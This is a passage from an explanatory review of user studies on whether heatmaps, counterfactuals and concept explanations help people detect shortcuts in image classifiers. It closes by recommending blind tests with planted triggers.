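An earlier study had a somewhat better result. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Their 2020 paper also tested heatmaps on birds and dogs with planted backgrounds. More than 80% of the testers had some experience with machine learning. The network with the spurious correlation had learned from pictures of ten dog breeds, each with its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated how ready the network was to be sold.

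With Gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for the normal network and 2 for the spurious one. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both, and people on average rated the spurious network slightly higher (3.05) than the normal one (2.81).

For every method, most testers said the spurious network's heatmaps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the network anyway. Testers rejected networks with other faults, such as one trained on random labels, more firmly, usually because the predictions were wrong. A network with a shortcut tends to be right on pictures that contain the shortcut, so its predictions on those pictures don't reveal the fault.

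The study may overstate how much the heatmaps helped. One of the prepared reasons testers could give for their rating was that the heatmap did not highlight the expected part, which may have prompted them to check for this. The artificial backgrounds alone may also have made some people suspicious, and there was no group without heatmaps for comparison.

### From an accurate heatmap to the right rule

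A person can miss a shortcut because the heatmap is wrong or because they misread a correct one. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the second problem with heatmaps whose correctness they could set exactly. Instead of images, they used noisy curves, each with a peak or valley added at a random place. A simulated AI assigned curves with an added peak to class A and those with an added valley to class B. The researchers either placed the heatmap over the whole added part or shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% overlapped.

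The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More accurate heatmaps helped people predict the model's answers. People were clearly less accurate with heatmaps at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers, and 11 of those 23 named a wrong pattern or none. A developer in the same position as those 11 could predict what a model will do without knowing what to remove from the training data.

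People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With the least accurate heatmaps, they did barely better than guessing on average, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI works.

Most people would find a hospital tag easier to recognise than a small bump in a noisy line, so the results may understate how well people can find visible shortcuts in photographs. But the task was also easier than a developer's, because the participants knew there was a rule to find and received feedback while they looked for it.

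### Studies in which explanations helped

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) returned to the classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the background, with controls that the original study lacked. Participants saw pictures with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw heatmaps. Participants then predicted its answers for new pictures without heatmaps. The classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so telling a husky from a wolf did not help them predict its answers.

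After three rounds, people who had trained without heatmaps predicted 63% of the answers, compared with 84% for those who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps and 78% for those who had seen SmoothGrad heatmaps. Another group, who saw maps of eye-catching regions computed without the classifier, predicted only 61%. The benefit therefore came from information about the classifier, not just from having something to look at. This is good evidence that heatmaps can help people work out a shortcut for themselves, at least when the shortcut fills the background and the pictures include many that the classifier gets wrong.

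In the same study, none of the six heatmap methods helped people predict how an ordinary ImageNet network separates kit foxes from red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where a network finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. If a heatmap highlights an ear, the network could be using the ear's shape, colour or texture.

A counterfactual image is a picture altered until the network's answer changes, so it can show which features the network relies on. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested counterfactuals with 240 people and a network that classified drawings of animals made of blocks. The network relied mainly on the position of the legs, but also on the animal's colour. With counterfactuals, 82% of participants recognised that colour mattered, compared with 59% with a plain grid of pictures sorted by the network's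 output.

But counterfactuals had no significant advantage overall. The altered pictures also changed the background very slightly, and 21% of the people who saw them wrongly concluded that the background mattered, compared with 4% of those who saw the grid. A third group saw automatically discovered concepts and gave the right answer only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. All three groups were given a list of five attributes to judge, so nobody had to think of colour themselves.

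The written answers help explain why people missed the colour. Many expected that if colour mattered, every blue animal would belong to the same class, and most who reasoned this way failed to find the shortcut. Natural shortcuts are seldom perfect either, so a developer who sees a few healthy patients with a hospital tag might dismiss the tag.

Several newer studies either tell people what to look for or test something other than finding a shortcut. The instructions in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describe the wolves in the snow and ask participants to mark irrelevant concepts. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that people who understood a biased loan model better tended to trust it less, but its survey asked them directly about bias. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 people rated how well generated pictures matched what a classifier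 responds to, which doesn't test whether they would have found a shortcut. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked people to name the pattern, such as bare branches, that activates a unit inside a network. Some searches for shortcuts require this step, but it doesn't show whether the network's answers depend on the pattern.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives people an easier question. Software alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, and a person judges whether the feature that should determine the label has also changed. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data. On images with a planted shortcut, human judgements improved the classifier, but less than judgements from a program that knew the right answers.

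With this method, a person needs to understand the task but doesn't have to name the shortcut. In principle it could also work for shortcuts people can't see, because two pictures that look the same to an expert should usually get the same diagnosis. But the software has to produce an image in which the shortcut changes. The researchers found that this requires a strong image generator, partly because some older ones favour features that cover few pixels.

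Developers can test how well their own team finds shortcuts by making the dry run blind. One person plants a feature, and colleagues who don't know what it is search for it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) recommends planted triggers as a benchmark because searching for them resembles searching for unknown faults, but the right answer is known. Some of its triggers are ordinary objects, such as a fork that makes a network label an image "cicada", and these are closer to natural shortcuts than a stamp in the corner is. The blind test should also include a network with nothing planted in it, to measure how often the team reports a shortcut that isn't there.
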